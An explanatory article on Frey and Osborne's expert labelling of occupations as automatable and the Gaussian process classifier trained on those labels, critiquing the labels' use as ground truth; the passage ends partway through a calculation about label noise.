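# Expert labels for whether occupations can be automated: the Frey and Osborne method and its use as ground truth in machine learning

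## Why researchers asked experts which occupations could be automated

Since the early 2010s, economists and machine-learning researchers have tried to estimate which occupations computers and robots could take over. Much of that work relies on a small set of expert opinions from the University of Oxford. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne (credited as Michael) worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 US occupations 1 if computers could do the whole job and 0 if they could not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. They estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk.

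Other researchers have since used the 70 labels and the 702 probabilities as correct answers when building and testing their own models, although nobody has observed whether those answers are correct.

### Occupations, tasks and ratings

The Oxford group used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each occupation is a type of work that may go by many job titles. A typical entry on O*NET OnLine, *Telemarketers*, has a code (41-9041.00), a one-line description (soliciting donations or orders over the telephone) and a list of twelve tasks. The tasks include delivering a prepared sales talk from a script and adjusting the script to suit particular customers, and several others involve keeping records of contacts and orders.

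Task descriptions are free text, and each occupation has its own list. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, compared the 20 tasks of child care workers with the nine tasks of data entry keyers and found none in common. A person can form an opinion from such lists, but they contain nothing that can be added up or ranked.

O*NET rates nearly every occupation on the same items. Most of the ratings come from surveys of workers and occupational experts. In the version that Blinder used, for instance, "assisting and caring for others" has an importance of 84 out of 100 for child care workers and 4 for data entry keyers. Many items also have a rating for the level of ability that the job demands. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb marks a low level, quickly packing oranges into crates a medium one, and performing open-heart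 surgery a high one.

One O*NET item measures how automated a job is now, but O*NET has no rating for how automated the job could become. Half of the telemarketers who answered the item called their job "moderately automated", and Virginia Career VIEW, a careers website that republishes O*NET data, shows the item as a score of 61.8.

The first six digits of an O*NET code come from the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages by these six-digit codes, so anyone who wants to turn opinions about occupations into numbers of workers has to use them. O*NET splits some of the classification's occupations into several entries, such as accountants and auditors. In such cases Frey and Osborne averaged the ratings. They began with the 903 occupations in the 2010 version of O*NET and kept 702 after merging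 entries and dropping catch-all titles without data. Those 702 covered 138 million jobs, about 97 percent of US employment.

When occupations are merged, one label has to cover different kinds of work. Blinder, who was studying which jobs could move abroad, split accountants and auditors into two occupations because he thought accountants' work could move and auditors' work could not. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a single label of 1.

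### Learning from labeled examples

Frey and Osborne used supervised learning, in which a model learns from a set of examples with answers attached, called the training set. Each example is described by numbers called features, which here were an occupation's O*NET ratings. The answer is called the label, and it was 1 for occupations judged automatable, such as data entry keyers, and 0 for those judged not automatable, such as registered nurses. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the labels from the features with few mistakes.

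A model can do well on its training set merely by fitting quirks in that data. Researchers therefore run a held-out test, in which they keep some labeled examples out of training and count how often the trained model predicts their labels correctly. If the model does well, they can apply it to examples that have no label. For example, telemarketers were not among the 70 hand-labeled occupations, but the Oxford model gave them a 0.99 probability of being automatable and ranked them as the most automatable of all 702 occupations.

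The experts' labels are used both to train the model and to test it. Machine-learning researchers call such labels the ground truth. The term suits many problems, because the labels record what happened. For example, a bank can train a model to predict which borrowers will repay by using its records of who repaid past loans. No such records exist for automation. A held-out test can show that a model reproduces the experts' opinions, but if the experts made the same mistake throughout, the model will reproduce the mistake and still pass.

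### Automation that has not happened leaves no data

Frey and Osborne would have preferred to rely on evidence rather than expert opinion. They wrote that the ideal experiment would compare two identical economies closed to trade, one with the new technology and one without, and that the next best option was to learn from history. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied how earlier computers changed the demand for different kinds of task. They found that computers replaced people mainly in routine work, which follows explicit rules. Frey and Osborne could not do a similar study of machine learning and mobile robots because few employers had adopted them yet.

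Frey and Osborne also doubted that automation would stay limited to routine tasks. In 2004 Levy and Murnane had given driving as an example of work that computers could not do, because a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that nobody could write down the rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne took this to show that automation had already moved beyond routine tasks. The episode is also awkward for their own method, which relies on expert judgment, because the judgment of two well-informed experts looked wrong within a few years.

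Researchers who wanted labels in 2013 had to ask people for their judgment. The Oxford paper acknowledges that whether an occupation is automatable "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised", at some unknown point in the future. Even the data on past automation are poor. Gallup's *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market* (2020), a report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, concluded that researchers still lacked the data to understand fully how new technologies affect work, and that no statistical agency in any country collected everything they would need.

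### Two precedents from research on offshoring

Economists had faced the same difficulty a few years earlier with offshoring, the movement of jobs to other countries. Few service jobs had moved yet, and economists wanted to know which others could move. Frey and Osborne took their method from two attempts to answer that question.

Blinder's method was subjective. He and a research assistant read each occupation's O*NET entry and asked up to three questions about it. They first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, as with child care workers, the job could not be moved offshore. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the work unit. Jobs that didn't require this, such as data entry keyer, were highly offshorable. For jobs that did, such as factory worker, they asked whether the whole unit had to stay in the country, as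 an oil field must but a factory need not. They then scored occupations within these groups from 0 to 100, giving data entry keyers 100, financial analysts 76 and sales managers 26. Blinder concluded that 22 to 29 percent of the US jobs of 2004 were, or would become, potentially offshorable.

He tried to build a mechanical ranking but gave up. O*NET rates "communicating with persons outside the organisation" as important for both editors and telemarketers. A formula would count that as a sign of face-to-face contact, but a person would know that editors write emails and telemarketers use the phone.

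Blinder admitted, and Frey and Osborne repeated, that another analyst might not arrive at the same scores, and that an analyst might bias them toward a favorite belief without noticing. To check his scores, Blinder hired a human resources professional to score the same 799 occupations without seeing his results. The two agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 cases, or 73 percent, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. Among the 202 jobs that both thought could move, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A later exercise with 901 Harvard business students, working in teams, produced a ranking closer to Blinder's, with a correlation of 0.60. A mechanical ranking that he built from five O*NET items had a correlation of only 0.16 with his own.

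Blinder took these results to mean that people judge offshorability better than formulas do. That is fair for cases like telemarketers, whom his formula ranked 208th of 259 and he ranked eighth. But the results also show that two careful people using the same database and criteria can disagree a good deal, especially about the cases in the middle.

The other precedent used a formula instead of scores assigned by hand. Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, chose eleven O*NET work activities. Activities such as processing information and interacting with computers raised an occupation's offshorability score, while activities such as caring for others and thinking creatively lowered it. The index gave three-quarters of the weight to an activity's importance and one-quarter to its level, then summed the results. Mathematical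 technicians ranked as the most offshorable service occupation and barbers as the least.

Anyone who applies the same formula to the same data will get the same list, but the formula itself depends on judgment. Jensen and Kletzer chose which activities to include and gave each a plus or minus sign according to their prior expectations. Blinder would have set some of the signs differently, because he thought the reasoning a job requires has little to do with whether it can move abroad.

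Frey and Osborne also objected that such a ranking can be no better than its variables, and that the O*NET ratings were not collected to measure offshorability or automatability. The objection is sound, but they chose a poor example. They cited Blinder's complaint about a ranking that placed lawyers and judges among the most tradable occupations and data entry keyers among the least. That ranking came from an earlier measure that used no O*NET ratings. It inferred that an occupation's services were traded over a distance if the occupation was concentrated in a few places. In the ranking that Jensen and Kletzer did build from O*NET, data entry keyers are the seventh most offshorable service occupation. Blinder's trouble with editors and telemarketers is better evidence for the objection.

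The Oxford method combined the two approaches. Like Blinder, the Oxford researchers judged occupations by reading task lists and job descriptions, but they labeled only the 70 they felt most confident about. They also drew on a workshop at Oxford. Like Jensen and Kletzer, they chose a few standardized ratings, nine in their case, to compare all occupations on the same terms. The new step was to use a model to learn from the 70 labels how the ratings relate to automatability, whereas Jensen and Kletzer had set the signs and weights themselves.

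Frey and Osborne expected this to limit the harm from subjectivity because they would make fewer judgments, all of them confident, and because the ratings would help to correct labels that were probably mistakes. The ratings can help correct isolated mistakes. If one occupation is labelled 1 and others with similar ratings are labelled 0, the model will lower that occupation's probability. But the model cannot correct a belief that the whole group shared, because that belief is in all the labels and the model learns it as a pattern. Confidence does not help much either, because experts can be confident and wrong, as Levy and Murnane presumably were about the left turn.

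### Can it, will it, and what happens to employment

The Oxford group labeled occupations by whether machines could do the job. That is a separate question from whether employers will use machines to do it, and from whether fewer people will then work in the occupation. Their paper makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

Whether an occupation will be automated depends on costs, laws and public attitudes as well as on what machines can do. A machine that can do the work may still cost more than the worker. Frey and Osborne point to eighteenth-century cotton spinning and weaving, which mechanized first in Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of capital. They also mention that California and Nevada had to change their laws before driverless cars could operate, and that the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion system of electronic patient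 records after doctors resisted it. Their model includes none of these factors. Blinder had also distinguished between jobs that can be offshored and jobs that are, noting that textile jobs can move abroad but the United States still has some textile workers.

Frey and Osborne did not always separate whether an occupation could be automated from whether it would be. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and wrote that workers in high-probability occupations were likely to lose out to computers "relatively soon". That is a forecast about adoption, so the paper itself gave readers some reason to take the 47 percent as a prediction of lost jobs.

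Adopting a technology does not necessarily reduce employment. Gallup summarizes an account by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation affects the demand for labor in three ways. It displaces people from some tasks, as online booking did to travel agents. It makes people more productive in the tasks they keep, as good software does for lawyers writing briefs, and this can raise the demand for their labor. It also creates new tasks, such as managing information networks. Total employment may rise or fall, depending on which effects are largest. Within a single occupation, a machine that takes over some tasks may leave people more time for the others.

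A fall in employment doesn't by itself show whether an occupation was automated. Blinder's table lists 400,860 telemarketers in 2004, and O*NET OnLine gives 67,400 for 2024. The two counts may come from different government series, so the size of the drop is approximate. The drop is consistent with the Oxford model, which put telemarketers at the top of its list of occupations at risk of automation, and equally with Blinder's score of 95 out of 100 for offshorability. Software or call centers abroad may have taken over the calls, or companies may have stopped making them.

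## How the experts' judgements became ones and zeros

In early 2013 Oxford's engineering department and the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology hosted a workshop called "Machines and Employment", where participants discussed which of a wide range of tasks machines could take over. The discussion informed Frey and Osborne's 70 labels and helped them settle on three kinds of work that computers do badly: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They called these engineering bottlenecks and picked the nine O*NET ratings to represent them.

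The labels and the ratings therefore have a common origin. People who have just been discussing why computers lack social intelligence are likely to label nurses and clergy 0. A model trained on those labels will predict that jobs requiring social intelligence are hard to automate, but that result partly reflects the workshop discussion. If separate groups had chosen the ratings and labeled the occupations, agreement between the ratings and the labels would have been stronger evidence.

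### Reading the task lists

Frey and Osborne called their reading of the O*NET job descriptions and task lists "eyeballing", the same word they used for Blinder's method. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland point out in *Behind the headline number* (2019) that Frey and Osborne did not use O*NET's standardized ratings at this stage.

Nine of the ratings were going into the model as features, and labelers who had seen them might have fitted their labels to the numbers. Leaving the ratings out avoided this risk, but it meant that specialists in machine learning had to judge what a surveyor or a loan officer does from a page of text. Frey and Osborne don't report asking anyone who worked in the occupations.

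### What the question left open

For each occupation, the group asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified" for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them, "conditional on the availability of big data". All three phrases are open to interpretation.

Specifying a task once meant writing down its rules, but Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had largely removed the need for that. They seem to have considered a task sufficiently specified once somebody can define a good result, with the machine learning the rest from data. This fits their explanation that computers struggle with creative work mainly because it is hard to state our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. The choice of meaning affects the labels. The group gave taxi drivers a 1, but anyone using the older meaning would have given them a 0, because nobody could write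 down the rules for driving in traffic.

Taken literally, "state of the art" means the equipment of 2013, yet Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". They could base this forecast on existing equipment because they believed that, outside the bottlenecks, almost any task could already technically be automated if somebody collected enough data.

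*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes the same labels as judgements about which occupations were at risk within two decades, which is different from the question the experts were originally asked. An expert in 2013 might have believed that no car could yet drive itself across a city, but that cars would do so by 2030. That expert would have labelled taxi drivers 0 under the original wording and 1 under Walsh's.

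The condition about big data is the most troublesome of the three. Coelli and Borland object that it required labelers to ignore the work of gathering information, which is an important part of many jobs. They count thirteen occupations labeled 1 that involve non-routine mental work, including surveyors, credit analysts and insurance claims adjusters. For twelve of the thirteen, O*NET's ratings for "getting information" are average or higher in both importance and level. If these workers collect the data, it is unclear where the data would come from without them.

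How serious this problem is depends on what the labelers took "big data" to mean. It could mean past examples for a machine to learn from, such as thousands of old car insurance claims and the adjusters' decisions on them. A labeler who understood it that way would still have asked whether a machine could inspect the damaged car. But it could mean all the information the job requires, including the facts of the current case. A labeler who understood it that way would have taken the results of the inspection as given, and would not have asked whether a machine could carry it out.

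Frey and Osborne's examples support both meanings. They expected records of how past students behaved in online courses to help software learn to tutor new students, which fits the first meaning. They also described driverless cars that carry a stored map of the whole road network and so need to sense less as they drive, which is closer to the second. The choice of meaning hardly matters for credit authorizers, who work largely from existing records, but it decides the label for surveyors, whose job is to measure the land.

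The group also allowed for task simplification, in which reorganizing the work might make a task automatable even if no machine could do it in its present form. Frey and Osborne's examples include the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems, which put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could locate themselves without having to recognize their surroundings. Builders can similarly move construction work from an irregular site into a factory, where robots can assemble parts under controlled conditions.

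Allowing for reorganized work is reasonable, because a lot of past automation depended on it. Labels that left it out would cover only machines that do everything as the worker did. But Frey and Osborne set no limit on how much reorganizing could count, and they did not record which labels depended on it.

The group labeled waiters and waitresses 0, but the trained model gave them a probability of 0.94. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) argued that the model was right, because a restaurant chain called Eatsa had since opened with no waiters at all. But a restaurant can do without waiters by redesigning its service, without building a machine for each of their tasks. Whether Eatsa proves the label wrong therefore depends on how much redesign the labelers were supposed to imagine. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal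 and economic effects*, an official account of the study's influence, makes a more cautious claim, mentioning only tablets that take customers' orders. Taking orders is one of a waiter's tasks, and a label of 1 required all of them to be automatable.

### One label for a whole list of tasks

Frey and Osborne gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered every one of its tasks automatable. The rule can be written as a product. Let *a* be 1 for a task that is automatable and 0 for a task that is not. For an occupation with *n* tasks,

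label = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

A single 0 makes the product 0, so a job with 19 automatable tasks out of 20 gets the same label as a job with none.

How much time a task takes makes no difference to the label either. O*NET records how often workers do each task, on a scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Under the all-tasks rule, a task done once a year can prevent an occupation from being labelled 1, just as a task that fills the day can.

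The rule makes sense if the aim is to find occupations that could disappear completely, since somebody has to do whatever the machines cannot. It is less useful for estimating how many workers employers will need. If machines take over 19 of a job's 20 tasks, one person may be able to do the remaining task where several people did it before, but the job is still labelled 0. The group could instead have recorded the share of tasks that could be automated, or kept a separate answer for each task. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) later did the second, asking more than 150 experts to rate individual tasks.

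The answers about individual tasks cannot be recovered from the model's output. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked what it would mean for a job to be 87 percent automatable. It could mean that every task is 87 percent automatable, or that 87 percent of the tasks are fully automatable and the rest not at all. The score is a probability that the whole occupation is automatable, so neither reading follows from it.

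Two computer scientists, Brandes and Wattenhofer, nevertheless tried to divide each occupation's probability of automation among its tasks. They required the average of the tasks' values, weighted by estimated working time, to roughly equal the occupation's probability, and they kept the values of related tasks as close together as they could. For judges, whose predicted probability is 0.40, their method gave a value of 1 to writing decisions on cases and 0 to reading the pleadings to find out the facts, although it is hard to imagine a machine that could write the decisions without being able to read the pleadings.

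The all-tasks rule also makes it much harder to be sure of a 1 than a 0. Labelers can justify a 0 by finding one task that machines clearly can't do, but to justify a 1 they have to be right about every task. Suppose an occupation has 17 tasks and an expert is 95 percent sure that each is automatable. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 17 are automatable is 0.95 to the power of 17, or about 42 percent. To be 90 percent sure of the label, the expert would have to be about 99.4 percent sure of every task. In practice the doubts are related, because a machine that can analyze one kind of record can probably analyze another, so the difference in difficulty is smaller than this calculation suggests. Even so, a group that applied the rule strictly and labeled only what it was confident about should have found zeros easier to give than ones.

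### The 70 labels

The group labeled only the 70 occupations it felt most confident about. It could instead have drawn 70 at random, or labeled more and marked some as unsure. Leaving out the doubtful cases should reduce wrong labels, but it also gives the model few hard cases to learn from. Frey and Osborne did not publish how confident the group was about each label, or which occupations it considered and left out.

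Of the 70 occupations, 37 received a one and 33 a zero. Coelli and Borland sorted them using the standard distinctions in labor economics between routine and non-routine work and between cognitive and manual work.

| Kind of work | Labeled 1 | Labeled 0 | Examples of 1 | Examples of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 13 | 24 | Loan officers, technical writers, cost estimators | Physicians, lawyers, economists, fashion designers |
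| Routine cognitive | 9 | 0 | File clerks, cashiers, paralegals | None |
| Routine manual | 10 | 1 | Sewing machine operators, bus drivers | Plumbers |
| Non-routine manual | 5 | 8 | Dishwashers, fast food cooks, parking lot attendants | Hairdressers, childcare workers, hunters and trappers |

Nineteen of the 20 occupations in the routine groups are labeled 1. An economist who believed that computers replace only routine work would have labeled nearly all of these the same way. Frey and Osborne's belief that automation would go further shows mainly in the 18 non-routine occupations that the experts also labeled 1, such as loan officers and technical writers. The real number is probably higher than 18, because Coelli and Borland categorized each occupation by its broad occupational group. This put bus and taxi drivers under routine manual work, whereas Frey and Osborne considered driving non-routine.

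One of the zeros, "Healthcare practitioners and technical workers, all other", is a surprising choice for a list of confident cases because it is a catch-all title for jobs in its field that don't fit under any other. The all-tasks rule may explain the label, since a title that covers many kinds of work is almost certain to include something that machines can't do.

The number of ones is also high for such a strict rule. According to the University of Oxford's account, a later analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey concluded that about 5 percent of occupations can be fully automated, which would be about 35 of the 702. For both McKinsey and the Oxford labels to be right, the Oxford group's 37 picks would have to include practically every fully automatable occupation in the United States. More likely, the group was more optimistic about the technology than McKinsey, or it did not apply the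 all-tasks rule to every occupation.

### Accountants and auditors, task by task

The label of 1 for accountants and auditors is a good test of how strictly the group applied the rule. The trained model also gave the occupation a 0.94 probability of being automatable. Coelli and Borland reprint the 17 tasks that O*NET lists for the occupation, which are shortened here and grouped by kind of work.

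| Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Keeping and checking records | Set up accounts and assign entries to them; check records and statements for accuracy; review data on assets, liabilities and income; prepare and verify annual reports |
| Inspecting physical items | Inspect cash, securities and canceled checks; compare inventory with the ledger |
| Looking for problems | Search data for fraud, waste and weak controls; judge whether accounting systems are efficient; evaluate financial and information systems and recommend controls |
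| Reporting and advising | Report to management on finances; write up audit findings; recommend changes in operations |
| Dealing with people | Interview workers about how they record transactions; confer with company officials; supervise audits and decide their scope; find out whether employees understand the organization's objectives |
| Designing systems | Develop and modify recordkeeping systems |

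The record-keeping tasks are the strongest reason for a label of 1. The data are already in the accounts, and much of the work is applying known standards to them. The inspections are harder for a machine, but simplifying the task would help, since a company that takes only electronic payments has no cash to inspect. Searching for fraud is partly pattern recognition. Frey and Osborne also thought algorithms had an advantage in tasks that call for subtle judgment, because they would be less biased than people.

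Coelli and Borland struggle to see how the experts agreed on a 1 for accountants. They argue that many of the tasks require interpreting information about an organization's performance, which economists usually thought AI would not take over. They add that some tasks involve interviewing staff, and that accountants also design the systems that automate parts of accounting.

The point about interpretation has weakened since 2019, because language models can now read and explain financial documents. But the group was asking about the state of the art in 2013, so later progress doesn't make the label correct.

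The tasks that involve dealing with people are the strongest evidence against the label, since Frey and Osborne themselves named social intelligence as a bottleneck to automation. Interviewing workers who may have something to hide requires it, as does supervising a team of auditors. Under the all-tasks rule, any one of these tasks should have been enough for a 0.

The label could still be defended by assuming that the work can be simplified enough. Companies might, for example, log every transaction so thoroughly that auditors no longer needed to interview anyone. But labelers who assumed this much simplification for accountants would have had to assume as much for other occupations, and several of the zeros would then look doubtful, such as the one for waiters.

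Coelli and Borland suspect that the experts had little information about the occupations and did not know them well. That may be so, but the O*NET list included the interviews, and the experts could have noticed them without knowing accounting. A simpler explanation is that the group skimmed the list and relied on its general impression of accountancy as work with numbers and records.

Merging accountants and auditors into one occupation made the problem worse, because auditors do most of the interviewing and supervising. A label of 1 (automatable) would have been easier to defend for accountants alone, though even they do a variety of jobs. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article on automation and employment trends notes that software may replace accountants who mainly prepare tax filings and leave those who do other work unaffected.

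### What the group did not document

Frey and Osborne did not report how many people did the labeling or who they were. In a footnote they thank fifteen people for "excellent suggestions", including the economists Claudia Goldin and David Dorn, the roboticist Paul Newman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but they don't say which of them attended the workshop or labeled anything. It is also unclear whether the labeling took place at the workshop, since they wrote only that they drew on the workshop.

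Later writers describe the group differently. Brandes and Wattenhofer refer to 70 machine-learning experts, which is probably a mix-up with the number of occupations. Walsh describes a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers. Coelli and Borland mention only machine-learning experts, as do Frey and Osborne themselves in 2018 and the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), a magazine-style article about their research. These descriptions imply different amounts of expertise behind the labels. Agreement among 70 specialists would be much stronger evidence of what the field believed than agreement among a handful of colleagues, and whether the group included economists bears on how well it understood the jobs.

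Frey and Osborne did not explain how the group turned several opinions into one label. The members may have voted, talked until they agreed, or deferred to whoever knew most about the technology. If they voted, a label that passed by one vote looks the same in the published list as a unanimous one. The Oxford paper contains no check like Blinder's second scorer. Other experts have since labeled the same 70 occupations, and those in Walsh's survey gave fewer of them a 1 on average.

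Frey and Osborne's accounts of the procedure also differ. In 2013 they wrote that they and the machine-learning researchers had labeled whole occupations after eyeballing the task lists. In 2018 they wrote that they had asked a group of experts to assess whether each task was automatable. The second account sounds more rigorous and leaves out Frey and Osborne's own part in the labeling.

Both accounts can be true if the group went down each list of tasks and kept only the final answer. But that would have required roughly 1,500 separate judgments for the 70 occupations, since Osborne and Frey put the number of task descriptions in O*NET at some 20,000, or about 22 for each of its 903 occupations. The 2013 paper includes none of these judgments, only the 70 labels in its appendix. The label for accountants and auditors also fits the earlier account better, because an expert who assessed their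 tasks one at a time would have had to decide that a computer could interview the staff.

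## Training a classifier on the 70 labels

The 70 labels cover a tenth of the 702 occupations. To score the other 632, Frey and Osborne trained a Gaussian process classifier on the labels and nine O*NET ratings.

### The nine bottleneck variables

| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Precise finger movements for handling very small objects |
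| Perception and manipulation | Manual dexterity | Quick hand and arm movements for handling objects |
| Perception and manipulation | Cramped work space, awkward positions | How often the job requires them |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Coming up with unusual or clever ideas and solutions |
| Creative intelligence | Fine arts | Knowledge needed to produce music, dance, drama or visual art |
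| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Noticing how others react and understanding why |
| Social intelligence | Negotiation | Bringing people together and reconciling their differences |
| Social intelligence | Persuasion | Changing people's minds or behavior |
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | Giving personal, medical or emotional support |

For eight of the nine variables, Frey and Osborne used O*NET's level rating and ignored its importance rating, because the examples on the level scale describe what a machine would have to do. O*NET OnLine's help page *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals. Lawyers need a level of 70 out of 100 because they often argue cases in court, while paralegals need only 54.

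People who fill in the O*NET surveys rate levels from 0 to 7. The website converts their average to a scale from 0 to 100:

standardized score = (rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating) × 100

A level of 5 becomes 71. Cramped work space is the exception among the nine, because O*NET records only how often it occurs.

Coelli and Borland count 246 job characteristics in O*NET and object that Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reasons for choosing the nine they used. For example, writing, design or complex problem-solving could also have represented creative intelligence.

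The nine variables also leave out some obstacles that Frey and Osborne described. They wrote that robots struggle in homes because homes are cluttered and irregular. The closest variable, cramped work space, records only tight spaces, so it would miss a large living room with toys all over the floor. This may be why the classifier gave maids and housekeeping cleaners a 0.69 probability of automation although the experts had labeled them 0.

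Occupations with higher scores on the three perception and manipulation ratings did not have lower probabilities of automation, although they should if these skills are bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland found no clear relation between the ratings and the 70 hand labels, and a positive relation between the ratings and the predicted probabilities. In Frey and Osborne's own results, manual dexterity averages 36 among occupations with probabilities above 0.7 and 22 among those below 0.3. Social perceptiveness follows the expected pattern, averaging 37 in the high-probability group and 51 in the low-probability group.

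This is probably because jobs done with the hands tend to need less creativity and social skill, so a classifier that learns to associate low social ratings with automation will give many manual jobs high probabilities. Coelli and Borland tried simpler models and again found positive or near-zero relations, so they suspect the hand-assigned labels more than the classifier. They also point out that a true bottleneck should prevent automation by itself, however low the other ratings are, but nothing in the classifier enforces this rule.

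### From nine ratings to a probability

The classifier treats each occupation as a list of nine numbers, called its feature vector. The training data are the feature vectors (**x**) and labels (*y*) of the 70 labeled occupations.

The classifier first turns **x** into a single score, *f*(**x**), which can be any positive or negative number. Statisticians call *f* a latent function because nobody observes its values. Frey and Osborne suggest thinking of it as a continuous measure of automatability. The logistic function then converts the score into a probability:

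P(*y* = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

The remaining step is to find *f*. The simplest method is logistic regression, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. A one-point increase in a rating changes the score by the same amount whatever the other ratings are, so the model cannot represent a case where dexterity matters only in jobs that also involve caring for people. Frey and Osborne wanted to allow for such combinations.

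A Gaussian process does not fix the shape of *f* in advance. It starts with a probability distribution over possible functions, and the labels then make some of those functions more probable and others less. The starting distribution depends on a covariance function, which sets how closely the scores of two occupations should agree, given their ratings. Frey and Osborne's preferred choice was the exponentiated quadratic:

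κ(**x**, **x**′) = *s*² × exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two occupations' ratings, and *s* sets how far scores typically are from zero. The length scale, ℓ, sets how quickly one occupation's influence on another decreases with distance. At a distance of one length scale, the covariance is 61 percent of its maximum, and at three length scales it is about 1 percent. In Brandes and Wattenhofer's summary of the method, an unlabeled job's probability is a function of its distance to the labeled jobs.

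Which jobs count as similar depends on how one measures similarity. Brandes and Wattenhofer made their own estimates by comparing jobs whose tasks O*NET lists as related. They estimated a 9 percent probability of automation for compensation and benefits managers, compared with 96 percent from Frey and Osborne's classifier.

Frey and Osborne also set the average of *f* to zero before training, so every occupation starts at a probability of 0.5. The labels of similar occupations then raise or lower that probability.

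The last step is to work out which functions fit the labels. The labels are ones and zeros, connected to *f* through the logistic curve, so the exact calculation is intractable. There would be an exact formula if they were measurements of *f* with bell-shaped errors. Frey and Osborne used an approximation called expectation propagation, which replaces each label's contribution with a bell curve and adjusts the curves until they are consistent with one another. The classifier then averages the probability over the remaining uncertainty about *f*.

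### An example with one rating and two labels

Suppose that social perceptiveness is the only rating, and that the experts have labeled two occupations. One has a rating of 20 and a label of 1, and the other has a rating of 50 and a label of 0. Let the length scale be 10, and suppose that the fitted scores for the two occupations are 2 and −2. Ignoring the remaining uncertainty, the score at any other rating *x* is

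*f*(*x*) = 2.02 × [exp(−(*x* − 20)² / 200) − exp(−(*x* − 50)² / 200)]

The multiplier is slightly more than 2 because each labeled occupation has a small influence on the other.

| Rating | Score | Probability | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.88 | Labeled 1 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.72 | Closer to the 1 |
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Halfway between the two |
| 50 | −2.00 | 0.12 | Labeled 0 |
| 70 | −0.27 | 0.43 | Some way beyond the 0 |
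| 90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Far from both |

Both exponential terms are almost zero at a rating of 90, so the score returns to its starting value of zero and the probability to 0.5. The occupation at 35 also gets 0.5, because the two labels have equal and opposite effects on its score. The probability alone therefore doesn't show whether the evidence is conflicting or missing. The classifier also calculates each score's uncertainty, which would help to distinguish the two cases, but Frey and Osborne published only the probabilities.

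A logistic regression through the same two points would give the occupation at 90 a probability of 0.0007, because its predicted probability keeps falling as the score rises. That makes more sense if social perceptiveness is a bottleneck, since a job that needs more of it should be harder to automate. The Gaussian process has no built-in assumption that the probability keeps falling. How often this matters among the 702 occupations depends on the length scale, which Frey and Osborne did not publish. If the length scale is long, few occupations would count as far from every label.

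### The test on held-out labels

To test the method, Frey and Osborne randomly split the 70 labeled occupations in half, trained the classifier on one half and used it to predict the labels of the other. They did this 100 times for each of three covariance functions and averaged the results. The three were the exponentiated quadratic, the rational quadratic, in which similarity fades more gradually over long distances, and a linear function, which amounts to logistic regression.

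| Covariance function | Average log-likelihood | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | −205.0 | 0.827 |
| Rational quadratic | −163.7 | 0.893 |
| Exponentiated quadratic | −163.3 | 0.894 |

An AUC of 0.894 means that, given a held-out occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, the classifier gives the higher probability to the one labeled 1 about 89 percent of the time. The two curved models performed almost equally well, and both did clearly better than the linear one. Frey and Osborne concluded that their judgments were "systematically and consistently related" to the O*NET ratings, which is evidence that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

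The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct labels, so it also depends on their size. That would make it the better guide to whether a probability of 0.9 deserves more trust than one of 0.7, but the published figures are hard to interpret. A model that gave 0.5 to each of 35 held-out occupations would have a log-likelihood of about −24, which is far better than −163. Frey and Osborne don't explain the scale. Either the classifier gave very low probabilities to the correct labels of some occupations, or the figures are totals over something larger than one test half.

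### Can the classifier correct the experts?

Frey and Osborne distinguished between the hand label, *y*, and the true label, *z*, which is 1 if computers can do the job. They described *y* as a "noise-corrupted version" of *z*, and they meant their published probabilities to be the probabilities that *z* is 1. Their claim that the classifier can correct mistaken labels depends on this distinction.

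The mathematics does less than this suggests. The equation for *z* is the same as the equation for *y*, with the same *f*, learned from the same hand labels. It has no term for how often the experts were wrong or in which direction. Suppose, for example, that they wrongly gave a 1 to a fifth of the occupations that computers could not do, and made no mistakes in the other direction. Then wherever the probability of a hand label of 1 was 0.7, the probability that the occupation was truly automatable would be only about 0.63, because

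0.63 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.7

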